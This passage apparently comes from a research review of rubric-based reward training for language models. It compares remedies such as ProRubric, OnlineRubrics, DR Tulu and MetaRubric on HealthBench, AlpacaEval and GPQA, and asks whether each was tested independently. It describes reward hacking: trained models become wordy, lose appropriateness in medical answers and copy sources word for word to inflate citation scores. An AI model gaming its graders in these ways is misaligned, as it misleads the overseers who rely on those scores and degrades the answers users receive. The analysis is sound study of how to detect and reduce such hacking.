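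The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses criteria specific to each conversation. The appropriateness score uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
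| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

RuscaRL, which also uses a weighted sum, lost as much appropriateness as the version without hints. ProRubric did better than both but still did far worse than the untrained model.

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so incomplete criteria can't be the only cause. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, which counts against length as the main explanation. But most of the loss remained even with ProRubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also hold.

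Two of the paper's comparisons weaken the case for ProRubric. When the judge rated the answer against the whole list at once, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues favoured, training recovered nearly 40% of the loss, compared with 38% for ProRubric. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, left appropriateness above the untrained model's. It also scored 35.1 on HealthBench in the main comparison, slightly more than ProRubric's 34.7. Unlike ProRubric, though, it lowered accuracy on medical and science exams by more than 5 points.

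All-or-nothing groups also bring back a problem that rubrics were meant to solve. An answer that meets four of a group's five criteria earns no more from that group than one that meets none. If the model rarely completes any group, GRPO again has few differences in reward to learn from.

The paper also repeats the comparison without rubrics, using two other judges. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the one trained on the weighted sum in 65.7% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so the result of a comparison without a rubric can depend on the judge. On writing tasks, both judges almost always chose the trained model, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse everywhere.

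### Criteria that change during training

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate every habit the model will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, which addresses this by adding criteria during training. For each prompt, the method compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds the new criteria to the original rubric and scores the answers with the expanded version.

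For example, a rubric might reward saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that says this and also adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks, but comparing it with a more focused answer can lead to a new criterion that penalizes irrelevant material.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that an incomplete rubric can distort the update by at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight tightens this bound. The proof doesn't cover added criteria that are wrong or badly weighted, and these are the main risk when a model writes the criteria.

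The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
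| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Correcting for length removes the entire benefit of the fixed rubrics, which is consistent with the long-windedness that Mahmoud and colleagues found. OnlineRubrics keeps a gain of 2 to 3 points after the correction. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the better version of OnlineRubrics scored 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for fixed rubrics, a difference of about four questions.

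*DR Tulu* applies a similar idea to its web-searching model. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's reports and search results and writes two kinds of criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information the model has just discovered, and negative ones penalise tricks such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. To keep the list short, the trainer drops any new criterion that gives every report the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most.

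That rule has two weaknesses. It would keep a criterion so vague that the judge's verdicts are random, because random verdicts vary as much as pass-or-fail scores can. And once the model stops using a trick, the criterion against it gives every report the same score, so the rule drops it. The trick could then return until GPT-4.1 detects it again. The evolving criteria still help overall, since training without them lowered the average score by up to 2 points.

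MetaRubric also revises its criteria during training, and one experiment suggests that the timing of these revisions matters. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The final criteria may be of little use early in training because they target mistakes the model hasn't made yet.

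### Which remedies had independent tests

A remedy for reward hacking needs to be tested with something other than the judge that supplied the reward, and the studies differ in how well they do this.

| Remedy | Source of the reward | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with separate physicians' criteria; exam answer keys |
| OnlineRubrics | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro on the researchers' own test sets; answer keys |
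| RLR³ | Programs and a specially trained judge | Answer matching; gpt-4o-mini for open-ended questions |
| MetaRubric | A model judge and a small reader model | GPT-5.5; the PubMedQA answer key |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1-mini | The benchmarks' official grading procedures |

ProRubric has the strongest test because its judge and criteria both differed from those used in training, and its main results average three training runs. Using a new judge with the old rubric can catch credit given wrongly, but it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, three new judges still preferred the worse answers as long as they were given the rubric.

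CHERRL is a test environment rather than a remedy. It uses Qwen3.5-27B as both the ordinary judge and the bonus judge, but the researchers also tested the trained models on outside benchmarks. None of the main results for these remedies relies on human grading. A blind comparison by physicians would be especially useful for the medical models, since the model judges give differing estimates of how much rubric training harms the medical models' answers.
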